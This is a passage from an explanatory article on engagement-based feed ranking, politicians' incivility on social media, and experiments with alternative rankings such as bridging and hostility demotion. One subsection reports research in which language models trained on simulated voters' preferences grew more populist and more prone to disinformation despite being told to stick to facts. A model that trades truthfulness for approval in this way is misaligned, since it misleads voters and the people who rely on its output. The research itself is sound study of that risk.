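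| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on moved opinions to the right. New users of the ranked feed became more critical of the investigations into Trump and of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasised, such as immigration and crime. The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Switching the ranking off did not measurably change any of these opinions.

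Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people followed. People who tried the ranked feed discovered conservative activists and began to follow them. They would have kept seeing those activists' posts if they had returned to the chronological feed, because turning off the ranking does not undo follows. To check this, the researchers examined the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the study. Posts by conservative accounts were about 60% more common in the feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological one.

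The explanation is plausible, but it rests on few people. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of those who began on the chronological feed, so the difference in the last row of the table amounts to roughly ten users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also somewhat older and better educated, and they may differ in other ways that affect how they respond to ranking. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such traits, but they could not measure others, such as a desire for control.

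The results help to reconcile the findings on X and Facebook, since the Meta experiments only moved people off the ranked feed, which had no effect on X either. But the persistence of the algorithm's effects explains only why leaving the ranked feed did not change opinions about policy and current events. Affective polarization on X did not change whether people left the ranked feed or joined it. Seven weeks may have been too short, or feelings about the parties may be too settled for this kind of ranking to change, although some experiments that deliberately re-ranked hostile posts have changed them.

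Ranking can therefore reward hostility without measurably making readers more hostile to the other party. Neither finding shows whether politicians have become more hostile in response.

### Why changing readers' feeds cannot reveal a supply effect

An experiment of this kind changes what its participants see, while politicians go on posting for everyone else. If one in a thousand of a senator's followers takes part, and the chronological feed halves the likes they give to the senator's attacks, an attack post that would have drawn 5,000 likes loses two or three, too few for anyone in the senator's office to notice.

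A larger sample would not solve the problem. Even if half of all users moved to a chronological feed and politicians changed their style, both halves would still read posts by the same politicians, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the change.

The same thing happens with changes from before the experiment began. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacks once made up 20% of politicians' posts, and that years of engagement-based ranking have encouraged politicians to raise the share to 30%. The ranking then selects from those posts, so attacks make up 36% of the political posts in a ranked feed.

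| | Politicians responded to ranking | Politicians attacked more for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks before ranking | 20% | 20% |
| Attacks in a chronological feed today | 30% | 30% |
| Attacks in a ranked feed today | 36% | 36% |
| Difference an experiment would find | 6 points | 6 points |
| Total effect of ranking | 16 points | 6 points |

The experiment gives the same result in both cases, although the ranking did far more damage in one than in the other, because it measures only how the ranking selects among existing posts. Milli and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own study. They noted that if people had learned to write what the ranking rewards, the ranking's long-term effect could be larger than the difference they found between the two feeds.

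Ranking may also have altered the chronological feed by influencing whom people follow, as it apparently did on X. A user who found and followed a combative politician through the ranked feed now sees that politician in both feeds. Researchers comparing the two feeds would then attribute that exposure to the user's own choice, even though ranking helped cause it. Gauthier and colleagues could measure some of this effect because part of their sample had been using the chronological feed. They could not measure how ranking affects what politicians write, because no group of American politicians on X was posting to an audience without ranked feeds.

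If a platform moved everyone to a chronological feed, all politicians' offices would lose the ranking's reward for attacks at once, and none would have to fear that a rival was still getting it. An experiment that moves only scattered volunteers leaves that competitive pressure in place. To find out whether ranking changes what politicians post, researchers have to study the politicians themselves and test whether an office attacks more after its attacks have been rewarded.

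## Whether politicians change their posting in response to likes and shares

A politician's office can learn by trial and error to write attack posts, without a plan or any knowledge of how the ranking works. If attack posts keep getting more likes than staff expected, staff write more of them. Psychologists and computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. Most research on how politicians respond to engagement tests some version of it.

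### A model of an office that learns from its counts

In the simplest version, the office has a rough estimate of what each type of post earns. After every post, it moves the estimate for that type part of the way toward the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate)

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1. The office then chooses the better-paid type more often, though not every time.

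Suppose a politician's office expects 100 likes from any post, but attacks earn 160 and other posts earn 100. After each post, the office moves its estimate for that type of post a tenth of the way toward the number of likes it received. The first attack raises the estimate for attacks from 100 to 106, and the second raises it to 111.4. After five attacks the estimate is about 125, and it keeps rising toward 160 in smaller and smaller steps.

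How much this changes the office's posting depends on how strongly the office responds to the difference in likes. Suppose attacks would make up 20% of its posts if it expected both types to get the same number of likes, and each extra like it expects from an attack raises the odds of choosing one by 1%. The share of attacks then rises to 24% after five attacks and eventually to 31%.

The share of attacks stops rising sooner if each attack earns fewer extra likes as attacks become more common. If the extra 60 likes fall by three for every percentage point above 20%, the office settles at 27%, where an attack still earns 39 more likes than another post. An office can therefore be learning from its likes even though it seems to be missing out on many by not attacking more often.

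### Spanish politicians and gender issues

In *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback*, Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens fitted a model of this kind to 1.5 million tweets that 1,265 members of Spain's national and regional parliaments posted between July 2016 and March 2019. They tested whether members wrote more about gender issues after their tweets on the subject had done well. They identified tweets on gender issues using a language model trained on about 20,000 tweets labelled by research assistants.

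The researchers judged each tweet by its retweets, compared with the same politician's other tweets from around the same time. Otherwise a politician who was simply gaining followers would have seemed to do better with every tweet. They updated the estimates with the formula above and modelled the choice of subject like this:

chance of tweeting about gender = logistic(baseline interest + responsiveness × difference between the two estimates)

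The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference is the politician's estimate for gender issues minus the estimate for everything else.

A learning rate of about 0.07 fitted the data best, which means that a politician needs about ten tweets on a subject to close half the gap between the feedback they expect and the feedback they get. When the difference between the estimates rose by one standard deviation of a politician's usual feedback, the share of tweets about gender rose by 7.7% in relative terms, or one percentage point for women, who wrote about gender much more often, and a quarter of a percentage point for men.

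A change of that size is also unusual, because each estimate averages many tweets. A single tweet that exceeds the politician's average by one standard deviation raises the estimate by only 0.07, which increases attention to the subject by roughly half a percent.

The evidence that politicians were responding to their own feedback is fairly good. Schöll and colleagues compared each politician with the same politician in other months, and removed changes that affected everyone in a given month, such as the surge of tweets around International Women's Day. In a placebo test, they replaced each politician's estimates with those of a colleague of the same sex in the same month, and the effect disappeared. If shared news had been driving both retweets and posting, the effect should have remained. News that mattered to only one politician or region could still explain some of the original effect.

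Tweeting about gender brought women a larger increase in retweets than it brought men, so women had more reason to specialise in the subject. Women devoted 11.2% of their tweets to gender issues, compared with 3.4% for men. The difference in feedback explains only about 2% of that gap, according to a rough calculation from the published estimates, on the model's own scale. Schöll and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because the method counts only changes within a politician's career and ignores lasting differences between politicians.

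The researchers showed that politicians respond to feedback, at least when choosing what to tweet about. Tweets about gender issues can be friendly or hostile, and the researchers did not test whether politicians became more divisive.

### Rising incivility in Congress

American evidence is more directly about hostility. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress with Perspective, the software that Motte also used. On its scale from 0 to 100, average incivility rose from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019, an increase of 23%. Most tweets were still civil in 2019.

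Some of this increase could reflect rude newcomers replacing polite members. Incivility rose by about 0.33 points a year across all tweets, and by 0.23 points a year after adjusting for each member's usual incivility. About 70% of the increase therefore seems to have come from members becoming ruder. The rest reflects replacement and missing data. Twitter let the researchers collect only the latest 3,240 tweets from each account, so they lacked early tweets from the most active members, who also tended to be ruder.

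Ordinary Americans' tweets also became less civil, by 28%, but adjusting for this hardly changed the result for Congress. Speeches in Congress did not become less civil between 1995 and 2020, which suggests that something about Twitter mattered. But speeches are an imperfect comparison because both chambers have rules against insulting colleagues. Attacks did become more common in members' email newsletters.

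Frimer and colleagues ran two tests of whether likes and retweets had encouraged the rise in incivility. The first was a mediation analysis, which tests whether a third quantity accounts for the link between two others. According to their model, the rudest possible tweet would have received 1.3 times as many likes as the most civil one in 2009, and almost eight times as many in 2019. Adjusting for the growing response in likes removed 74% of the rise in incivility, and adjusting for retweets removed all of it.

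This result is limited evidence that likes and shares made politicians less civil. Incivility and the likes and shares it earned both grew over the same ten years, so adjusting for one would shrink the rise in the other even if neither caused it. Trump's presidency, for example, could have made both members of Congress and their followers angrier. The researchers acknowledged this problem and found that tweets about Trump accounted for part of the rise in incivility.

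In their other test, they calculated how strongly likes rose with incivility in each stretch of 50 tweets from an account, then measured how uncivil the next 50 tweets were. Members were more uncivil after stretches in which likes had risen more strongly with incivility, even after accounting for how uncivil they had already been. The researchers found similar results with stretches of 30 and 80 tweets, and with retweets instead of likes.

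Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it means only that past rewards help to predict later rudeness, which can happen without learning. For example, in the first month of a two-month scandal, a member's followers might share every insult about it. In the second month, the member might post more insults because they are angrier. The test result would still suggest learning, even if the member never looked at the retweets.

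The published equation adjusts for past incivility but not for the date, so long-running news stories could affect the result. This concern is realistic because incivility on Brazilian political Twitter peaked during heated events and then fell, according to *Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics* (2025). Frimer and colleagues' evidence fits the learning explanation, but it would be stronger if they had compared members' tweets from the same weeks, as Motte did when estimating the reward for rudeness.

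### Positive and negative tweets in three European countries

Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, applied a simpler model to almost 1.6 million tweets that members of British, Spanish and Greek parliaments posted in 2021. Software labelled each tweet positive, neutral or negative. The model predicts the average tone of the next tweets from the current tone and from which tweets are getting the retweets:

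next tone = a × current tone + b × share of retweets going to positive tweets + c × share going to negative tweets

Politicians' tweets tended to be more negative after negative tweets had attracted a larger share of the retweets. In all three countries studied, the tone of opposition members followed the response to negative tweets more closely, while the tone of governing-party members followed the response to positive tweets more closely. Formentin concludes that politicians adapt their tone to engagement.

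But the model uses retweets of everyone's tweets to predict each member's tone, so it can't show that members learn from the response to their own posts. When a minister is caught in a scandal, for example, people share criticism of the government and opposition members write more of it, whether or not they look at their retweet counts.

The model's forecasts are not evidence that retweets influenced anyone either. On a scale from −1 to 1, its typical error for British members was 0.142, compared with 0.163 for a forecast that the tone would stay exactly the same. That forecast is easy to beat, because an unusually negative day tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Based on the correlation that Formentin reports between current and later tone (0.42), a forecast that used only this tendency and ignored retweets would have an error of about 0.137, lower than the model's, if the correlation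 was the same in the test period.

Tone is also a broad measure. A tribute to flood victims may count as negative, and a cheerful boast about beating the other party may count as positive.

### Candidates who leave engagement unclaimed

Congressional candidates seem to pass up a good deal of engagement. Ramaswamy and Bailey found that tweets about divisive issues did better than tweets about the economy or health care. They also examined what candidates chose to write about, using 2.2 million tweets by 1,207 candidates in the 2020 election cycle and 1.25 million by 1,275 candidates in the next.

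Candidates mostly wrote about subjects that voters called important in surveys, including the economy, health care and education. Those who gained the most engagement from divisive issues were no more likely to discuss them. Even challengers, who need attention to compete with a sitting member, did not shift toward these issues. Ideologically extreme candidates and those in safe seats discussed them more, but gained no more engagement from doing so than other candidates did.

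Diminishing returns explain part of this restraint. The extra engagement from a divisive issue typically shrank the more a candidate posted about it, much as Motte found with rudeness. But even after heavy use, divisive issues generally drew more engagement than the issues voters cared about. Ramaswamy and Bailey suggest that the remaining restraint comes from candidates wanting to seem authentic and in step with their voters. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it directly.

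Diminishing returns also make comparisons between candidates harder to interpret. Suppose two candidates could each gain 50% more likes by tweeting about guns. The first notices this and tweets about guns until the gain falls to 20%. The second never notices and could still gain 50%. A researcher who compares them will find that the candidate with less to gain tweets more about guns, and may conclude that engagement has no influence, even though it influenced the first candidate.

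Ramaswamy and Bailey's results suggest that candidates do not post mainly to attract attention. Candidates would not have kept posting so much about the economy and health care if likes had largely determined their choice of subjects.

### Tone and topic

Candidates might respond to likes by changing their tone instead of their topic. Dropping health care would mean neglecting a subject voters want to hear about, but a candidate can easily keep discussing it and attack an opponent's record. If this explained the conflicting results, researchers should have found that likes affect tone but not topic.

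In *From Attention to Dialogue*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied about 82,000 posts from 2020 and 2021 in which US state legislators replied to, mentioned or retweeted someone from the other political side. For each week, they compared how often these posts exceeded the legislator's usual engagement with how often the legislator's other posts did. They then looked at what the legislator wrote the following week.

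After weeks in which posts to the other side had drawn high engagement, Republicans mentioned people from that side about 2% more often, and Democrats about 1% more often. Their posts also contained slightly more words that express opinions or positive emotion, and Republicans used more words that explain causes. These changes in style were tiny, about 0.01 standard deviations. Their posts showed no sign of more anger or toxicity, even though uncivil replies brought Republicans 18% more engagement.

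Biswas and Lin see this as a sign that engagement can encourage constructive exchanges. However, they measured engagement with all posts to the other side, not just uncivil ones. A legislator whose friendly reply did well has no reason to become rude the next week. Counting words is also a crude way to identify constructive posts, since an insult can express an opinion too. Their result shows that a popular week does not automatically make politicians harsher, but not whether politicians repeat insults that drew high engagement.

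The results do not divide neatly by tone and topic:

| Study | What might change | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schöll and colleagues | Topic | The same politicians in different months | A small shift toward the rewarded topic |
| Ramaswamy and Bailey | Topic | Candidates with more or less to gain | No shift toward rewarded topics |
| Frimer and colleagues | Tone | Each account's past and future tweets | More rudeness after rudeness did well |
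| Formentin | Tone | Tone before and after changes in pooled retweets | Tone followed the retweets |
| Biswas and Lin | Tone toward the other side | Consecutive weeks | No increase in anger or toxicity |

The small size of the effect may explain more of the conflict between findings. Suppose a candidate devotes 10% of tweets to guns, and these tweets consistently get 0.3 standard deviations more feedback than the candidate's other tweets. If the candidate responded as strongly as the Spanish politicians did, the share would rise to about 10.2%. Researchers following the same person for years might detect such a change, but a comparison of different candidates would miss it because they also differ in their districts, opinions and opponents. Politicians can therefore respond to likes even if likes have little effect on their overall agendas.

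The Spanish estimate covers one subject, and politicians may respond more strongly when insults earn them likes and shares. The Polish party that blamed Facebook for its shift to negative posts described a far larger change than any of these researchers found.

### Campaigns, supporters and new staff

*Trapped in a Vicious Cycle of Political Negativity and Incivility* (2025), published in *American Politics Research*, reports that engagement feeds further negativity and incivility on social media, but only before elections. This may be because candidates have the most to gain from attention then, especially if insults raise support for only about a week, as Motte's results suggest.

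This finding is hard to reconcile with the others. Schöll and colleagues found learning in Spanish data that ended before the 2019 general election. Formentin chose 2021 because none of the three countries held a national election that year, although Scotland, Wales and Catalonia held regional ones. Neither study examined exactly the same behaviour as the pre-election study, so politicians might adjust which subjects they post about in response to likes and shares all the time, but adjust their use of insults mainly during campaigns.

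Campaigns also change the tone of politics for reasons unrelated to likes, sometimes for the better. *Modulation of Democracy*, which covers 4.3 million tweets by members of national parliaments in the EU between 2018 and 2020, found that opposition parties sent more positive messages during campaigns, while parties behind in the polls were more negative. A struggling party might post more attacks at the same time as its worried supporters share more of them, which would make it look as if the party were learning from the shares.

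Politicians may also follow their supporters without paying much attention to like counts. Kwakwa's *Congress Members Are More Likely to Follow Issue Priorities, Not Lead Them* summarises research by Barberá and colleagues, which found that members of Congress respond more to the issue priorities of their party's supporters than to those of the general public. Supporters who care about an issue will like posts about it, but will also phone the office, attend meetings and talk to activists. A member who responds to those contacts would appear to be responding to likes.

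Staff changes can also make a politician appear to be responding to likes and shares. Suppose a member hires a communications director who writes sharper posts and is good at getting them noticed. The first month's attacks do well, and the account attacks more in the second month because the director is writing more of the posts. The director would have written the same posts even if the first ones had done poorly. None of these researchers could see who wrote each tweet. Turnover can hide learning as well, because an employee who has learned what works may take that knowledge to another office.

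### An experiment that gave users more engagement

Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by raising some people's engagement at random. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) report such an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* For two weeks, Twitter raised the ranking scores of some users' tweets, so that more people saw those tweets and, on average, more people reacted to them. The other users served as a comparison group.

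Most users did not significantly change their behaviour. On average, each additional reaction led a user to spend about 8.4 seconds more on Twitter over the following two weeks. But for the most responsive 1%, the increase was more than two minutes, about 19 times the median user's increase. Extra engagement also led users to post more and like more of other people's tweets.

The experiment provides strong evidence that engagement causes some people to post more. It is weaker evidence about politicians, who have professional reasons to post and often have staff to do it. The most responsive users tended to have many followers, as politicians do, but they used Twitter less regularly than others, whereas a busy congressional office uses it regularly.

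Mummalaneni and colleagues measured how much people posted, not what they wrote, so a user who replaced ten polite tweets with ten rude ones would have shown no change. Twitter also boosted users' tweets in general, so users had no reason to conclude that one type of tweet did better than another. To test the learning model, a platform would have to boost only certain types of post, for example by boosting a random selection of politicians' civil criticism, and see whether the politicians then wrote more of it.

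### Language models that learn from simulated voters

Campaigns can also automate this kind of learning by having a language model write messages and training it on the ones that do best. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with simulated voters. They gave a language model the biography of a real congressional candidate and had it write two campaign statements. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose the statement they preferred. They then trained the first model to write more like the statements these simulated voters chose.

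In a variation called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the simulated voters' comments. They did this with two small models, Qwen and Llama, using 1,024 candidates for training and another 1,024 for testing. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the statements for populist language and disinformation. The results with text feedback were as follows:

| | Qwen before training | Qwen after | Llama before training | Llama after |
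|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests won against the untrained model | – | 53.0% | – | 54.9% |
| Statements with populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Statements with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

Both models became more persuasive to the simulated voters, but also more populist and less truthful, even though El and Zou had told them to stick to the facts. In one example, a model's statement called the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training and described "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterward. El and Zou had not asked for attacks on the left, but training on the simulated votes had rewarded such language.

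The paper's summary combines results from two models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populism. The training method that produced Qwen's increases gained it only 2.4 percentage points in votes. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%. The increases in disinformation and populism are relative to their starting levels, so Qwen's 12.5% increase means that about 30 statements in 100 were populist instead of 27.

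Competition for an audience can make a language model less truthful, but it does not always do so. When El and Zou trained models to write popular social media posts about news articles, the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

A campaign that had a model write its posts and judged it only by likes and shares could become more divisive even if no one on the staff wanted it to. Staff who write their own posts can refuse to repeat an insult that worked, but they may not notice if a model has learned to use insults. The model could also try thousands of versions in the time a person needs to write a few.

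The experiment does not show that politicians learn the same way, or that real voters would reward the same language. El and Zou checked their results with real people only for sales pitches, where participants preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time. The simulated voters judged each pair of statements only once, so the experiment could not account for real voters who tire of a candidate's attacks or later learn that a claim was false.

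## Ranking posts by something other than engagement

Politicians seem to adjust their posts at least slightly to the response they get, so a platform might change what they write by changing what its ranking rewards. Platforms and researchers have tried five main approaches:

| Change to the ranking | How it treats a post | What it rewards a politician for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weights on replies and shares | Gives less credit for a predicted argument or reshare | Posts that people like without arguing about them |
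| Demoting hostile posts | Scores the text for hostility and moves the worst posts down | Criticism that stays below the cut-off |
| Bridging-based ranking | Moves up posts that people on different political sides value | Posts that some opponents approve of |
| Ranking by chosen values | Compares the values in a post with those the reader has chosen | Posts that appeal to the values readers chose |
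| Less political content | Shows fewer political posts of every kind | Posts that the software does not classify as political |

All five leave the visible counts in place, so a politician's office would still see the likes on an attack post.

### Meta's changes to political posts

Meta has tried two of these approaches on a large scale. In February 2021 Facebook said it would temporarily show less political content to some users in Canada, India, Brazil and the United States. In August it called the results positive and announced further tests in Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland, in a statement quoted by Owen (2021). In some tests it was also changing how it ranked political posts, giving less weight to how likely people were to comment or share and more to how likely they were to give negative feedback.

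The invented progress report scores 0.10 and the invented attack post scores 0.42 when a like counts 1, a reply 15 and a share 5. If all three actions count 1, the scores are 0.056 and 0.092, so the attack post still ranks higher. If the software also predicts that one reader in 500 will ask for fewer posts like the attack, and gives that request a weight of −20, the attack post loses 0.04 and falls to 0.052, just below the progress report.

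Most readers who ask for fewer such posts are presumably the politician's opponents, so the attack would mostly be ranked lower in their feeds. The politician would lose angry replies but keep supporters' approving responses. Politicians also could not be sure which posts the change affected, since Facebook did not reveal how it defined "political", as Owen pointed out.

Meta ended its broader reduction in political content and news in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election victory. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the reduction using 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions to the news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the outlets did not post less. Over the same period, reactions to 21 pages unconnected with news, including those of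 Walmart and Netflix, rose by 78%, so a general loss of interest in Facebook can't explain the fall.

Reactions to low-quality outlets fell especially sharply and also recovered the most. The recovery began around the November 2024 election, before Meta reversed its policy, so interest in the election may explain part of it. The data end in mid-February 2025, only weeks after the reversal.

Talaga and colleagues studied news pages, not politicians' pages. If politicians had lost readers in the same proportion, an attack post's audience would have fallen from 60,000 people to 13,200, and a progress report's from 20,000 to 4,400. The attack would still have had three times as many readers, but its lead would have shrunk from 40,000 to 8,800. Showing less politics of every kind gives politicians less reason to attack on Facebook, but it doesn't encourage them to write anything better. It also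 makes it harder for people to learn what their representatives have done.

### Demoting hostile posts

A platform can instead demote only the posts most likely to turn people against the other side. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a score that software can use for ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a similar score on people's own X feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

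A language model read each political post and counted how many of eight attitudes it expressed:

- hostility toward the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to working with the other party
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- a biased reading of politically charged facts

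A post that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile. "The governor's budget will close three rural hospitals" probably expresses none of them, however angry the author is. A post that calls the other party's voters liars who hate the country, rejects any deal with them and dismisses official figures as their propaganda might express four. Under this system, a politician could criticise opponents freely but would lose reach by telling followers to shun them. A politician could also keep a post with four of the attitudes from losing its place in the feed by removing one.

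The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days for each participant. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' For You feeds, while a comparison group kept X's own order. A parallel experiment moved extra hostile posts up. Altogether, 1,256 American partisans completed the study.

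| Difference from the comparison group | Hostile posts moved down | Extra hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party after the study (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party while scrolling (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

A change of two degrees is small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. The true effect of demotion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The effects on anger had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody measured whether the warmer feelings lasted. All participants used X on a computer and had feeds with at least 5% political content, so the effect on less political users may be smaller.

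Demotion did not measurably change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. But people liked 4.2% of posts with demotion and 5.0% without it, and a larger study might have shown that this difference was real. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than milder political posts. This doesn't contradict the finding that members of Congress get more engagement when they attack, because the comparison here is between posts by different authors and uses a narrower definition of hostility.

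### Posts that both sides value

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different political sides value. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe its purpose as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides". They want to make political conflict more constructive, not to make everyone agree.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of bridging-based ranking in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a language model to estimate, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post. A post's score was the lower of the two ratings, and only posts that scored at least 3 qualified.

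Here are the two invented posts again, with invented ratings:

| | Engagement score | Rating from the politician's side | Rating from the other side | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | 0.10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Attack post | 0.42 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The attack post ranks first by engagement and last by bridging. Only a better rating from the other side would raise its bridging rank, because supporters already give it the highest rating. A post that criticises the road contract's cost and gives figures might get a 4 from supporters and a 3 from the other side, so criticism could still rank well by bridging.

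Platforms can find posts that bridge political divides in other ways. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), a platform can identify groups of like-minded users by whom they follow or which news sources they read, without defining "left" and "right". It could also ask a sample of users how they feel about the other side after reading certain posts. Ovadya and Thorburn cite evidence that simply showing people more posts from opponents can worsen relations, so that approach is less promising.

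The best-known working example of bridging is X's Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, in which volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if raters with different viewpoints, which the software infers from their earlier ratings, have found it helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022) reports surveys showing that this method was better than one without bridging at choosing notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful.

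A method that works for corrections by volunteers may not work for posts by politicians. People may rate a senator's post based on the senator's party, regardless of what the post says. If opponents gave every post a 1, the progress report and the attack would tie, and the politician would gain nothing by being civil. Another open question, according to Ovadya and Thorburn, is how many posts on ordinary platforms both sides approve of.

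YourView, an Australian website that ran before the country's 2013 election, applied the idea to people instead of posts. Participants earned a credibility score mainly by writing comments that won support from people who disagreed with them on the issue. A similar score for politicians would give them a longer-term reason to be civil, since one popular insult could lower their credibility on later posts.

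### Values that users choose

Readers could also choose what the ranking should favour. The system that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built uses 19 values from a well-established psychological theory, including caring, achievement and independent thought. A language model labels the values that a post expresses, and each user sets a positive or negative weight for each value:

score = sum of (user's weight × strength of that value in the post)

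Suppose a reader gives caring a weight of 2 and dominance a weight of −1. A post about help for disabled constituents that fully expresses caring scores 2. A post that attacks opponents for abandoning disabled people and boasts of a crushing win at the next election fully expresses both values, so it scores 1. The attack ranks lower, but above a post that expresses neither value. Politicians would therefore have a reason to appeal to their followers' values, but they could do so while being hostile.

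In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, researchers reordered each person's X feed and asked them to tell the new version from X's original. Participants generally could, but found it harder when the ranking combined several values. The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average similarity of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Participants recognised their chosen values in their feeds, but the researchers did not test whether the feeds reduced hostility toward the other party. A feed built on people's values may spare them attacks on their own side and keep the attacks they enjoy, as may a feed built on the posts they say they want to see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that a company or government could use the method to impose its values on everyone.

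### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the broadest test of alternative rankings so far. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose rankings, chose three with a panel of judges, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The main sample was 9,386 Americans. About 1,400 were randomly assigned to each ranking, and twice as many to a comparison group.

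| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with reasoning, personal stories, curiosity, compassion, respect or shared interests |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, stereotypes, fearmongering and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration |
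| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

The second ranking used this formula:

score = average of bridging qualities − ½ × manipulative qualities − ½ × toxic qualities

The manipulative qualities included fearmongering and stereotyping, and the toxic ones included insults and threats. Suppose a reasoned criticism of an opponent scores 0.4 for bridging, 0.2 for manipulation and 0.1 for toxicity. Subtracting half of each of the last two scores from the first gives a total of 0.25. An insulting version with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, in the same order, gets −0.35. A politician could still criticise opponents, but would gain by giving reasons and leaving out the insults.

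On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. The polarization index combined people's feelings toward both parties with how comfortable they were having friends from each. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other fell by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, but taken by itself this result was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It also isn't directly comparable with the two-degree change on X, which was only in warmth toward the other party.

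The results for each ranking varied. Figures in bold are statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level:

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (seconds a day) | X (seconds a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −18 | +9 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−22** | **+29** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−27** | **+21** |
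| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +4 | **−30** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−23** | +11 |

Only Add News and the ranking that both promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones clearly reduced polarization individually. Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no clear effect, but the two bridging rankings were not statistically distinguishable, so it is uncertain how much the demotion added. Diverse Approval, the closest to the two-sided rating in the worked example, had the smallest estimated effect. That may be weak evidence about bridging itself, because the researchers had not systematically checked the language model's predictions against real people's ratings.

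Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, when asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something harmful. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Both inserted posts from accounts that users did not follow, and people may dislike bad news or posts that contradict their assumptions. Even the added news did not make people measurably better informed.

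According to the paper's main estimates, participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook, 12 fewer on Reddit and 19 more on X. These are changes of roughly 7% to 11%, because people used each site for only a few minutes a day on a computer. But the overall figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone, and in a simple average of the five rankings, the increase on X is only 8 seconds. The gain on X therefore probably doesn't apply to all five.

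The effect on polarization may have been small partly because the extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Some rankings also began in October, about three months before the final survey. Only 3,739 people completed that survey, but completion rates were similar across groups, which makes a serious bias less likely. Northwestern University reported that, in a separate experiment on Bluesky, a more diverse feed reduced toxic political content without making users' overall experience worse.

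### When software misjudges anger

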